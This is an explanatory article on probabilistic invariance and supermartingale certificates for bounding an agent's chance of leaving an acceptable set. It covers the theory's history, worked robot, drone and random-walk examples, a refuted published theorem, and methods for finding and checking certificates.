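# Probabilistic invariance certificates and partial safety guarantees for AI agents

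## What does it mean to bound the chance that an agent ever leaves an acceptable set?

A supermartingale certificate is a function that proves an upper limit on the probability that a system subject to chance ever enters a forbidden state. Control engineers developed the method for machines such as robots and aircraft, whose motion they can describe with equations but whose disturbances (gusts, wheel slip, sensor noise) they can describe only with probabilities. The function assigns a number to every state. If the number is low where the system starts, high in every forbidden state, and never rises on average from one step to the next, then the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state is at most the low number divided by the high one. Checking these conditions requires looking only one step ahead, so nobody has to simulate the whole future. Researchers have recently begun to ask how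 much of this reasoning applies to AI agents.

### An agent and its surroundings as one random process

The *state* of a system is a description of everything at a given moment that affects what happens next. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes* (Soudjani, Abate and Majumdar, 2015) gives the example of a row of masses connected by springs and dampers, with a random force pushing on each mass. The state has to include every mass's position and velocity, because where the masses go next depends on both. When the state is complete, knowing the system's earlier history doesn't improve a forecast made from the current state. Mathematicians call this the Markov property.

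An agent's *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which it picks its next action. The surroundings respond to the action, again partly by chance. Averaging over the actions that the policy might pick gives one rule for the agent and its surroundings together:

P(next state | state) = Σ over actions of π(action | state) × P(next state | state, action)

Here π is the policy. The left-hand side is the *transition kernel*, the rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current one. Engineers often write the same thing as an equation, s(t+1) = f(s(t), ζ(t)), where ζ(t) is a fresh random disturbance at each step. Soudjani and colleagues note that the two descriptions are equivalent, because an equation and a noise distribution determine a kernel, and every kernel can be written as an equation of this form.

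The *initial states* are those in which the system may start, and the *acceptable set* contains the states the agent is allowed to be in. Most papers call this the "safe set", but "acceptable" is more cautious, since membership means only that whoever wrote the specification permitted the state.

In a toy example, a warehouse robot is in the middle of its lane, on the margin, or off the lane, and the first two positions are acceptable. When it patrols from the middle, its wheels slip with probability 0.01 and it ends up on the margin. Otherwise it stays in the middle. From the margin, it steers back to the middle with probability 0.9 and slides off the lane with probability 0.1. One policy is to patrol forever. Another is to patrol in the same way, except that at each step in the middle the robot decides with probability 0.05 to drive into a charging dock and switch off for good. The floor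 and wheels are the same under both policies, but docking changes the kernel by lowering the chance of moving from the middle to the margin in one step from 0.01 to 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095.

### One step, a thousand steps, forever

People often quote the chance of a violation at the next step when they need the chance of one within some number of steps T (the *horizon*), or of one ever. For a robot that starts in the middle of the lane, these chances are as follows.

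| Chance of having left the lane | Within 1 step | 2 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols without end | 0 | 0.1% | 9.4% | 63% | 100% |
| Patrols, sometimes docks | 0 | 0.095% | 1.85% | 1.86% | 1.86% |

Both policies look perfect over one step and are nearly indistinguishable over two. Over all future time, however, the patrolling robot is certain to leave the lane, while the docking robot very probably never will. They differ in their *hazard*, the probability of leaving at the next step given no exit so far. The patrolling robot's hazard settles at about 0.1% per step, and any fixed risk repeated forever makes an exit certain. The docking robot's hazard shrinks towards zero, because the longer it goes without leaving, the more likely it is to be in its dock.

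The same arithmetic applies to conversations with a language model. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) starts from a per-turn guarantee that, whatever an adversary types, there is a probability of at least q that the next reply is safe and the conversation keeps at least a fixed fraction of its margin of safety. All k turns are then safe with probability at least q^k. Adding up the chances of failure instead gives a weaker lower bound, 1 − k(1 − q). With q = 0.999, the two bounds are 90.5% and 90% for 100 turns, and 37% and zero for 1,000 turns. A bound of zero is called a *vacuous bound* because it is true of any system. The q^k bound also approaches zero as k grows, so a per-turn figure of 99.9% guarantees almost nothing over a long enough conversation.

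### Invariance, certain and probable

For a system without noise, a set is *invariant* if every path that starts in it remains in it for all time. In 1942, Mitio Nagumo proved a condition for invariance that one can check on the set's boundary alone. Roughly, if the equations of motion have unique solutions and the motion at the boundary never points outwards, the set is invariant. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, uses this condition to derive a safety test.

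This no longer works when the system is noisy. One can still require the system to stay in the set under every possible disturbance, which engineers call robust invariance, but Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Safe Probabilistic Invariance Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, point out that this is often too strict for practical problems. Prajna explains that random inputs usually have no hard upper limit, so a worst-case analysis, which treats very rare disturbances the same as common ones, tends to conclude only that the system is unsafe.

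*Probabilistic invariance* replaces a yes-or-no answer about whether a system stays in a set with a probability that it does. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions with Bayesian Inference for Unknown Stochastic Differential Equations* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls a set invariant with respect to (x, T, p) if a system that starts in state x stays in the set from time 0 to the horizon T with probability at least p. Wu and colleagues study the infinite-horizon version and seek lower and upper bounds on the probability of staying in the set forever that hold for every state in a given initial set.

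For some systems with noise, a controller can achieve p = 1, but Wang and colleagues explain that the control inputs may then have to grow without limit near the boundary of the set. No real motor can deliver such inputs, so accepting a p somewhat below 1 often makes the problem solvable with actual hardware.

When the horizon is finite, one can in principle compute the probability exactly by working backwards from the last step, as Soudjani and colleagues describe. With no steps left, the patrolling robot's chance of staying in the lane is 1, both in the middle and on the margin. With one step left, the chances are 1 and 0.9. With two left, the chance from the middle is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.999, and so on. This is easy with three positions. When the state is continuous, each step requires a numerical integration at every state in the acceptable set, so in practice people divide the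 space into cells and approximate. Working backwards is impossible with an infinite horizon, because there is no last step to start from. Simulation can't provide a guarantee either, because no finite number of runs can establish what happens over an endless future, as Neustroev (2026) observes in *The Treachery of Certificates*. A certificate is a way to bound the probability despite these limits.

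### An unfavourable game

A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything known so far, is no larger than its present value. In symbols, E[M(t+1) | history up to t] ≤ M(t). Kushner (1974), in *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability*, offers a picture: the successive fortunes of a player in an unfair game. A gambler who puts £1 on red at a European roulette wheel wins on 18 of the 37 numbers, so each spin costs about 2.7p on average. Some evenings go well all the same, since the definition restricts only the average. If the game is exactly fair, the fortune is a *martingale*. (The "super" misleads nearly everyone at first. It refers to the present value, which sits at or above the expected next one.)

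If a gambler starts such a game with £2 and never stakes more than they have, their chance of ever holding £100 is at most 2%, however they vary their bets. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that a nonnegative supermartingale ever reaches a high level.

The certificate assigns the docking robot a score of 0 in the dock, 2 in the middle of the lane, 12 on the margin and 100 off the lane. From the middle, the expected next score is 0.9405 × 2 + 0.0095 × 12 + 0.05 × 0 = 1.995, which is less than 2. From the margin, it is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8, which is less than 12. In the dock, the score stays at 0. So until the robot leaves the lane, its score behaves like a gambler's fortune in a losing game. Since the score starts at 2 and reaches 100 if the robot leaves the lane, the chance that the robot ever leaves is at most 2/100, or 2%. The true chance is 1.86%.

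In general, a certificate V is a nonnegative function of the state that is at most α on the initial states, is at least β on the unacceptable states, and does not increase in expectation at any step taken from an acceptable state. The chance of ever leaving the acceptable set is then at most α/β. Here α is 2 and β is 100.

The same scores fail the check for the robot that patrols without end, because its expected next score from the middle is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 12 = 2.1. No other scores could give a correct bound below 1, since this robot is certain to leave eventually. The example shows that we can't prove anything about a robot from the scores alone, which supports a distinction that Neustroev draws. The certificate is a function that assigns one number to each state, while the supermartingale is the process we get by combining that function with the dynamics and a rule for when to stop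 keeping score.

### From betting to barrier certificates

The mathematics began in an argument about gambling and the meaning of randomness. In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed to define a random sequence as one in which no rule for choosing trials, based only on earlier results, changes the long-run frequency. Jean Ville, a French student who attended a mathematical seminar in Vienna in 1934–35, found that this definition admits sequences that probability theory rules out. For any countable list of rules, some sequence passes them all even though its share of heads approaches one half from only one side. In his 1939 thesis, Ville let the gambler vary the stakes as well as choose the trials, and called a sequence random if the gambler's capital did not grow without limit.

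Hardly anyone understood Ville's idea at first. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, report that Paul Lévy, one of the leading probabilists of the century, admitted in 1964 that he had never quite understood Ville's definition. The idea survived because the American mathematician Joseph Doob rebuilt it within the standard theory of probability, where it became central. Doob gave Ville full credit, and Ville's own *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville (May 1955)* quotes him as saying of martingales that Ville was "the first to study them systematically".

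Harold Kushner brought supermartingales into control engineering in the 1960s, especially in the 1967 book *Stochastic Stability and Control*. Engineers already used Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities that fall along every path of a noiseless system, to prove that the system settles down. Kushner required only that the quantity not rise on average. If a quantity V meets this condition wherever it is below a level λ, a path starting at x stays in that region forever with probability at least 1 − V(x)/λ. Kushner stresses that some paths may still leave the region, unlike in the noiseless case.

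There was still no practical way to find such functions. *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2004) supplied one for systems whose equations are polynomials, by turning the search into a convex optimisation problem, a type that computers solve efficiently. The name *barrier certificate* comes from the worst-case setting, where the function separates the system's paths from the forbidden region. In a thesis the following year, Prajna called the stochastic method the first computational one to give a verifiable upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe states. Earlier numerical methods had approximated that probability with grids or random simulation, but could not guarantee the accuracy of the answer.

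People concerned with AI agents became interested in certificates because an agent may act for many steps without supervision, and its testers see only a sample of its runs. A certificate bounds the risk across all the runs that a model of the system allows. ARIA, a British government research agency that funds mathematics meant to safeguard AI, has funded a project on supermartingale certificates by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham.

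### In what sense the guarantee is partial

The 2% bound on the docking robot is a theorem, but it covers only the chance that the robot leaves its lane. A robot that stays in its lane and drops a crate on someone has not violated the specification, unless the specification includes "has dropped a crate" in the state and excludes it from the acceptable set.

The bound also depends on where the robot starts. If a worker sets it down on the margin, its starting score is 12 and the bound on its chance of ever leaving the acceptable set rises to 12%, even though the policy and the certificate are the same.

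The bounds also differ in their time horizon. The docking robot's bound holds for all future time. The patrolling robot can have a useful bound only for a limited period, say 9.4% over 100 steps. When that guarantee expires, someone has to establish a new one or switch the robot off.

Even when all the theorem's assumptions hold, an agent may still leave the acceptable set. If the bound is 2%, an operator with 500 docking robots could see as many as ten of them, on average, leave their lanes. The bound does not measure how bad that would be, which depends on what is beside the lane. A 2% chance may be excellent if the robot would only scuff a wall, but it is unacceptable beside a stairwell that people use.

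The dependence on a model is, to my mind, the most serious of these limits — 

because the arithmetic of a certificate looks the same whether the model is right or wrong. Suppose the margin is slicker than the engineers measured, and the robot slides off it with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1. The true chance of ever leaving the lane is then about 3.7%, nearly double the certified limit, although every line of the original calculation still checks.

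Measuring more carefully helps, but it introduces a second probability. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) replaces each estimated transition probability with a range that the data support, then takes the worst case over those ranges. Where there are too few observations of an action in a given state, the method assumes nothing about what follows. The true probabilities all lie within the ranges with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. The agent can therefore leave the acceptable set even if the certificate correctly bounds that chance at a few per cent, and the bound itself may be wrong if the data were unrepresentative.

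## How does a one-step check bound the whole future?

If a score never rises on average at any step, its average after a million steps is no higher than where it started. And if the average of a nonnegative score is low, only a small share of runs can have a high score. The whole argument uses these two facts, but it needs care with runs that enter the unacceptable set and then leave it.

A random walk can illustrate each part of the argument. Suppose a system's risk level is a whole number that starts at 0 and has no lower limit. At each step, the level rises by one with probability 0.4 and falls by one with probability 0.6. Level 20 is unacceptable. The level falls by 0.2 per step on average, but a long enough run of increases would carry it to 20.

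### What the function has to satisfy

A certificate V must satisfy V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere, V(x) ≤ α at initial states, V(x) ≥ β at unacceptable states, and E[V(next state) | x] ≤ V(x) at acceptable states. The last condition does not restrict how V changes once the system is in an unacceptable state. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same conditions for neural-network controllers. It sets β to 1, so the bound is the value of V at the starting state.

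For the random walk, a natural guess is V(x) = r^x for some number r. The last condition becomes 0.4r^(x+1) + 0.6r^(x−1) ≤ r^x, which simplifies to 0.4r² − r + 0.6 ≤ 0 and holds for every r from 1 to 1.5. Each of these values gives a valid certificate with α = 1 and β = r^20, so the bound is r^−20. With r = 1 the bound is 1, which is vacuous, and with r = 1.4 it is about 1 in 837. The largest allowed value, r = 1.5, makes the score a martingale and gives the tightest of these bounds, about 1 in 3,325 (0.03%).

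The bound can fail if V is allowed to be negative. The level x falls by 0.2 per step on average, so V(x) = x meets the other three conditions, with α = 0 and β = 20. The bound would then be 0/20, which would mean the walk could never reach level 20, but it can. A few runs can climb to 20 while the average stays low, because other runs sink far below zero and cancel them out, and this cancellation is impossible when V is nonnegative.

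### From one step to all of them

Ville's inequality turns the conditions into a bound. The proof starts the system at x₀ and follows its score until it first reaches β, then freezes the score at whatever value it has then. Every unacceptable state scores at least β, so the state must be acceptable before the freeze. The expected next score is therefore no higher than the present one. After the freeze, the score doesn't change. The score, frozen this way, is therefore a supermartingale.

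The average of V over all possible runs is at most V(x₀) after one step, and it never increases from one step to the next. So it is at most V(x₀) after T steps, for any T.

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average m is at least β with probability at most m/β. If the probability were larger, those high values alone would push the average above m. Applied to the frozen score, the inequality gives a probability of at most V(x₀)/β that the score is at least β after T steps. Because of the freeze, that probability is the same as the probability that the score has reached β at some time up to T.

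The bound V(x₀)/β is the same for every T. As T grows, the probability that the score has reached β by step T converges to the probability that it ever reaches β, which is therefore also at most V(x₀)/β. The system can't enter an unacceptable state without its score reaching β, and V(x₀) is at most α, so the chance of ever leaving the acceptable set is at most α/β.

For the random walk with r = 1.5, the bound is exact. The average score stays at 1. A run that reaches level 20 lands on it exactly, because the level moves one at a time, and freezes with a score of about 3,325. Every other run keeps drifting down, and its score shrinks to zero. The runs that reach level 20 therefore account for the entire average in the long run, so their share must be about 1 in 3,325. An elementary calculation gives the same result. Let u be the chance of ever climbing one level. Then u = 0.4 + 0.6u², since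 after a step down the walk has two levels to climb. The relevant solution is u = 2/3, so the chance of climbing twenty levels is (2/3)^20, or about 1 in 3,325.

Most certificates are looser than this. The bound overstates the chance of crossing the boundary if runs jump well past it, if the expected score falls at some steps, or if runs settle permanently at an intermediate score.

The one-step condition has to hold at every acceptable state, including states the system seldom visits. Suppose that at level 10 alone the walk goes up or down with equal probability. The expected next score there is then 8.3% higher than the current score. Fewer than 2% of runs reach level 10, but the true chance of reaching level 20 rises by nearly half, to about 1 in 2,236, so the bound of 1 in 3,325 is wrong. The error is much larger than 8.3% because a run that reaches level 10 tends to return to it several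 times.

### Why the score has to freeze

Without the freeze, Markov's inequality would bound the chance that the walk is at level 20 or above at a given moment, not the chance that it has ever reached that level. After 1,000 steps the walk is on average at level −200, and the chance that it is then at 20 or above is practically zero. But the chance that it has visited level 20 at some point is still about 1 in 3,325. *Controlled Supermartingale Functions for Stochastic Differential Equations*, by Ghanbarpour, Berger and Sankaranarayanan, gives separate bounds for the two cases. When the score tends to shrink, the bound for one fixed moment falls exponentially with time, while the bound for a whole interval does not.

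Freezing the process also removes what happens after level 20 from the calculation, since it has no effect on the chance of getting there. Suppose that a system which reaches level 20 always escalates to level 40 at the next step. Its raw score then jumps from 3,325 to about 11 million, and the raw process is no longer a supermartingale. *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (Xue, 2024) builds the freeze into the system itself by defining a modified system that stays where it is once it leaves the acceptable set. The original system has left the set by step T exactly when the modified one is outside it at step T, so the probability of leaving at any point up to step T can be found from the modified system's state at that step alone.

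The freeze also shows why Neustroev distinguishes the function V from the supermartingale built on it, since V alone does not determine when to freeze the score. One can freeze it when it reaches β, as above, or only when the system enters an unacceptable state. These rules differ when V is also high at harmless states. For example, the formula for V might treat left and right alike in a corridor where only the right-hand wall is dangerous. Both rules produce valid supermartingales from the same function. Neustroev leaves open how best to formalise the passage from function to process, including these choices and side conditions.

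### When the score can't be kept from rising

A drone flies down a corridor, and its sideways offset from the centre line is x metres. At each step, the controller removes a fifth of the offset and a gust adds a random push, so the next offset is 0.8x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. The drone starts at the centre. The walls are at x = ±1, so |x| ≥ 1 is unacceptable.

At the centre the controller has nothing to correct, and any gust pushes the drone outwards. A score that is lowest at the centre must therefore rise on average from there. Steinhardt and Tedrake note in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* that this is typical, and that no true supermartingale exists unless the noise dies away near the point where the controller tries to hold the system. For Gaussian noise and a bounded acceptable set, the underlying reason is that the system is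 certain to leave the set eventually, like the robot that patrols without end, as Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*.

Over a finite horizon there is a remedy. Let the expected score rise by at most c per step, where c is the *slack*. The proof barely changes. Freeze the score on exit, as before. Its average now rises by at most c at each step, so after T steps it is at most V(x₀) + cT, and Markov's inequality gives

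P(exit within T steps) ≤ (V(x₀) + cT)/β.

Steinhardt and Tedrake call such a function a c-martingale and credit Harold Kushner with very similar bounds. A quantity that grows slowly takes a long time to become large, an idea they compare to amortised analysis in computer science. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) applies the same relaxation to systems that move in discrete steps, and searches for a function whose starting value and slack are both small.

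The bound is tighter when the expected rise in V per step is small compared with β, the value of V at the wall. For V = x², the expected next score is 0.64x² + 0.01. The largest expected rise is 0.01, at the centre, and β is 1. Over 100 steps the bound is (0 + 100 × 0.01)/1 = 1, which is trivial because no probability can exceed 1. Other choices of V give much tighter bounds for the same drone.

| V | Value at the walls (β) | Slack (c) | Bound for 100 steps |
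|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1 | 0.01 | 100% (vacuous) |
| x⁴ | 1 | 0.00092 | 9.2% |
| exp(5x²) | 148 | 0.054 | 4.3% |
| exp(10x²) | 22,026 | 0.118 | 0.058% |
| exp(15x²) | 3.27 million | 0.264 | 0.0008% |
| exp(18x²) | 65.7 million | 16.4 million | over 100% (vacuous) |

For V = exp(15x²), a standard formula for Gaussian noise gives an expected next score of 1.195 × exp(13.71x²). Near the centre, this is higher than the present score, and the gap peaks at about 0.264 when the drone is about 26 centimetres off the line. Further out, the expected next score is lower than the present score. The starting score is 1, so the bound is (1 + 26.4)/3,269,017, or about 8 in a million.

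Exponential functions work well here because large Gaussian deviations are so rare that the score can climb steeply towards the walls without raising the average much. But with exp(18x²), the controller's correction no longer offsets the noise anywhere, and next to the wall the expected score can rise by a quarter of β in one step. Steinhardt and Tedrake search among functions of this exponential type, and point out that a cubic or higher term in the exponent would make the expected score infinite. In one of their examples, an upright pendulum must stay within 30 degrees of vertical for an hour, which is 360,000 steps. Their exponential reaches about 30 million at the edge of the region, so even a slack of 1 at every step would give a bound of only about 1%.

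We can easily bound the drone's true risk another way, because its offset at each step is Gaussian with a standard deviation of at most 0.167. The walls are therefore at least six standard deviations away. Adding up the chances of reaching a wall at each of the 100 steps gives a total of at most about 2 in 10 million. The certificate's bound of 8 in a million is correct, but it is at least 40 times the true risk.

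A better proof rule can also tighten the bound without changing the function. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, review a rule that uses the expected fall in x² when the drone is far from the centre. With V scaled so that β = 1, the margin is defined as 1 − V before an exit and zero afterwards. If the expected next score is at most (1 − κ)V + κ for some fixed fraction κ, then the expected margin keeps at least a fraction 1 − κ of its value at each step. The margin is never more than 1 and is zero after an exit, so the expected margin can't exceed the probability of still being inside. For x² this works with κ = 0.01. The drone therefore stays inside for 100 steps with probability at least 0.99^100, or 37%, and the bound on exit falls from 100% to 63%. This is a much smaller improvement than the change to exp(15x²) gave.

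### The tightest certificate is the answer itself

Let h(x) be the true probability that a system in state x ever leaves the acceptable set. At an unacceptable state, h is 1. At an acceptable state, h(x) = E[h(next state)], because the chance of ever leaving is the average of the chances at the possible next states. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) notes that h therefore satisfies every condition on a certificate, with β = 1. The bound it gives is exact. By Ville's inequality, every other certificate scaled to β = 1 is at least as large as h at every state, so h is the lowest such certificate.

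For the random walk, h(x) is 1.5^(x−20) at every level up to 20, which is the certificate above divided by β. For the docking robot, the true chances of ever leaving the lane are 1.86% from the middle and 11.68% from the margin. The scores of 2 and 12 used earlier to certify the robot are these percentages rounded up.

Computing h exactly means solving an equation at every state by dynamic programming, which quickly becomes intractable as the number of state variables grows. A certificate only has to satisfy an inequality, and many simple functions may do that even when h has no simple formula. Chen and colleagues use the connection to give a proof by backward induction that needs no stopping rule. In the simplest case, there is no slack. With no steps left, the chance of exit is 0 inside the acceptable set and 1 outside, so V/β is at least as large as that chance at every state. Suppose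 the same is true with n steps left. With n + 1 steps left, the chance of exit from an acceptable state is the average of the n-step chances at the next state. This is at most the average of V/β at the next state, which the one-step condition keeps at or below the current V/β. So V/β bounds the chance of exit for every n. If there is slack, each extra step adds c/β to the bound.

Some published conditions are stricter than necessary. In the dynamic programme, the value at an unacceptable state is 1, but the usual proofs still require the inequality for the scaled score to hold there, which restricts the constants one may use. Chen and colleagues drop that requirement and get strictly less conservative conditions.

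In *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) treat abstractions, the main alternative to certificates, as another way to approximate the dynamic programme. An abstraction covers the state space with finitely many cells and computes bounds for each cell. They find that abstractions can come as close as desired to the best possible guarantee, given enough computation, but methods based on barrier functions can't. One obstacle over a finite horizon is that the exact probability of exit depends on how many steps remain, and a single function of the state plus a constant slack usually can't match it at every stage. A certificate that changes with time can come closer, but it is harder to find.

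### What converse theorems add

Ville's inequality shows that a certificate implies a bound. A *converse theorem* shows that if a bound holds, a certificate exists. In one sense this is trivial, since h is always available. But nobody may be able to write h down, and knowing that it exists doesn't help someone searching among polynomials. The useful converse theorems guarantee a certificate in some form one could find.

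Abate and colleagues prove a general version, which also covers goals that the system should eventually achieve. Their example is a gambler who wins £1 with probability 0.51, loses £1 with probability 0.49, and stops when the money is gone. Starting with £10, the gambler goes broke with probability (49/51)^10, or about 67%. A lower bound on this probability can be certified by choosing a ceiling of £y and bounding the chance that the gambler reaches it before going broke. The certified lower bound is about 62% with y = 50 and about 66.4% with y = 100. The bound leaves out runs that reach the ceiling and go broke later, so it gets closer to the true probability as y grows but never equals it. This matches the theorem, which guarantees certificates arbitrarily close to the true probability for systems with infinitely many states. An exact certificate exists if the number of states is finite.

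The gambler's certificate needs a second function to show that the money doesn't stay between £0 and the ceiling forever. The distance to the ceiling, y − x, works because it falls by 0.02 on average with each bet. Neustroev derives a general rule: if a nonnegative score V falls by at least ε per step on average, the process takes at most V(x₀)/ε steps on average to finish. With a ceiling of £50, the gambler therefore takes at most 2,000 bets on average to go broke or reach the ceiling.

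In *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification*, Xue (2026) proves a result for continuous-time systems over a finite horizon. If the true probability of leaving the safe set is strictly below the required limit at every initial state, then a certificate exists that is a polynomial in the state and time. The proof starts from the exact probability of staying in the safe set, which solves an equation similar to the heat equation. This solution is smooth enough for polynomials to approximate closely, and the gap between the true probability of exit and the limit leaves room for the approximation error. If the dynamics and the sets are also described by polynomials and meet a standard algebraic condition, a computer search through polynomials of increasing degree is guaranteed to find a certificate at some finite degree.

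In *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, Xue and Ong (2026) study the probability that a system reaches a target before it leaves the acceptable set. An earlier converse theorem covered one starting state at a time, using a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that shrinks the value of a success for every step it takes. Each starting state has a γ that works, but over infinitely many starting states the required factors may approach 1, and then no single γ, and so no single certificate of this kind, works for all of them. Xue and Ong prove that a single γ does work for all of them if the initial states form a closed and bounded set, the dynamics are continuous, the acceptable and target sets exclude their own boundaries, and the probability of success is strictly above the required level at every start. Converse results for random systems are still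 fairly scarce, according to *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026).

A failed search still does not show whether the system's risk is within the limit. Xue's theorem guarantees that some degree will work but does not identify which, so a search that fails at degree 12 may succeed at 14. If the system is too dangerous, the search fails at every degree without ever proving the danger. The theorem does not cover a system whose true risk exactly equals the limit, because there is no gap between the two to absorb the error.

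The assumptions also exclude some ordinary machines. Xue's theorem requires noise that pushes the state in every direction at every point in the acceptable set. The row of masses and springs described earlier fails this condition because random forces change the velocities directly but the positions only through the velocities. Such a system may well have a polynomial certificate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

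### A published guarantee that was false

Andrew Clark's *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020; published in *Automatica* in 2021) contains a theorem asserting that, even with noise, the system stays in the acceptable set for all time with probability 1. This would be a much stronger guarantee than a small probability of exit. The theorem uses a function h (not the exit probability above) that is positive inside the acceptable set and zero on its boundary, and it requires the controller to keep the average rate of change of h at or above −h. Without noise, this rule is sound because h can fall no faster than exponential decay, which never reaches zero.

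So, Clark and Fan (2023), in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*, refute the almost-sure guarantee with a simple counterexample. Let x be an uncontrolled Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a fair random walk. Let the acceptable set be x ≥ 0, and take h(x) = x. The average rate of change of h is 0, which is above −x whenever x is positive, so the condition holds. Yet x doesn't stay positive. If it starts at 1, it has a 32% chance of crossing zero by time 1 and a 92% chance by time 100.

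A limit on how fast the average of h falls can't rule out exits, because a few very high values can keep the average up. If this process is frozen when it first hits zero, its average stays at 1 forever, but by time 100, 92% of runs are stuck at zero and the other 8% have an average value of about 12.5. Ville's inequality avoids this problem by using a score that is high outside the acceptable set, so exits raise the average.

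The error in the proof is in an induction over time. The proof picks a level θ above zero, divides time into intervals at the moments when h crosses θ upwards or downwards, and shows, one interval after another, that h stays above a comparison process. This covers all future time only if the crossing times tend to infinity, which they don't for a Brownian motion. A Brownian path that reaches θ crosses it infinitely often in any stretch of time immediately afterwards, however short, so with probability 1 all the crossing times in the list coincide. The induction therefore goes through infinitely many intervals of zero length, and the proof doesn't cover any later time.

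Clark's paper also has a theorem about reciprocal barrier functions, which grow to infinity at the boundary, and its proof used the same induction. Although So and colleagues could neither repair that proof nor find a counterexample, they proved the theorem by a different method. The guarantee requires control inputs that grow without limit near the boundary, as already noted for p = 1, and the inward push must also grow fast enough. If the noise in h has constant strength 1, the system still reaches the boundary with positive probability when the push grows like 1/√h, but never reaches it when the push grows like 1/h with a coefficient of at least one half.

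By then, other works had used the false theorem's guarantee. The five that So and colleagues list include papers on networked multi-agent control and on robots whose position is uncertain. A 2021 paper by Wang, Meng, Smith and Liu had used the same functions but relied only on finite-time bounds, which the error does not affect.

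## How are certificates found and checked, and how large a system can they cover?

To apply a certificate theorem, one must first find a function V that meets its conditions. For the docking robot, four scores were enough, and checking them took three short sums. But a system with a continuous state has infinitely many states to check and infinitely many candidate functions. Engineers therefore usually use one program to propose a function and another to check it.

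### Why checking is easier than finding

Once someone has proposed V = exp(15x²) for the drone in its corridor, the checker has to show that 1.195 × exp(13.71x²) exceeds exp(15x²) by no more than 0.264 anywhere between the walls. This inequality has one variable, and ordinary calculus is enough to prove it. But the proof gives no method for choosing an exponential or the number 15, and the choice of number matters because exp(18x²) is useless.

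Only the checker has to be reliable. If a proposed certificate is invalid, the checker rejects it and only time is lost, but a faulty check can produce a false guarantee. The proposal can therefore come from a guess, a neural network trained by trial and error, or a language model.

Checking can still be very hard. A single state where the conditions fail is enough to refute a candidate certificate, but to confirm it, the checker must show that the conditions hold at every state, accounting each time for an average over all possible disturbances. The size of system that certificates can cover depends mostly on how fast the checking effort grows with the number of state variables.

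### Searching among polynomials

The method that Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas introduced in 2004 covers all states at once by using the fact that squares are never negative. Suppose V = x⁴ for the drone. The expected next score is then 0.4096x⁴ + 0.0384x² + 0.0003, so a slack of c is enough if

x⁴ + c − (0.4096x⁴ + 0.0384x² + 0.0003) ≥ 0

at every x. When c is about 0.000924, the left-hand side equals 0.5904(x² − 0.0325)². This is a positive number times a square, so it can't be negative anywhere. It is also where the slack of 0.00092 for x⁴ comes from.

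A computer can find the function V and the proof together by treating the coefficients of V as unknowns and solving for values that make the polynomial in each condition a sum of squares. This is a semidefinite programme, a kind of convex optimisation problem.

The computation required grows steeply with the number of state variables and the degree of the polynomial. To write a polynomial of degree 10 as a sum of squares, the programme needs a 21 × 21 matrix if there are two state variables, and a 3,003 × 3,003 matrix with about 4.5 million separate entries if there are ten. The equations of motion must also be polynomials, which excludes most neural-network controllers. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, note that even some simple stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function, so a search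 among polynomials fails for them however long it runs.

### The learner and the verifier

Lechner and colleagues instead used a neural network as the certificate, alternating between training and checking it. Their certificates prove that a system settles into a given region with probability 1. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues extended the method to tasks in which the system must, with probability at least p, reach a target without first entering an unsafe state.

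The certificate, called a reach-avoid supermartingale, meets the usual conditions with α = 1 and β = 1/(1 − p), so the chance of reaching an unsafe state before the target is at most 1 − p. For p = 0.9, the score must be at least 10 wherever the system is unsafe. The one-step condition is stricter than usual because the expected score must fall by at least some fixed ε > 0 at every step outside the target while the score is below 1/(1 − p). As with the gambler's second function, this steady fall means the system can't wander forever between the start and the target.

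The procedure first trains a controller, also a neural network, by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for entering the unsafe set. The learner then trains V on sample states, using a loss function that adds a penalty wherever V is too high at an initial state, too low at an unsafe state, or does not fall enough on average. It estimates this average by simulating several possible next states and taking the mean of their scores. The estimate may be wrong, but an error at this stage only produces a poor candidate.

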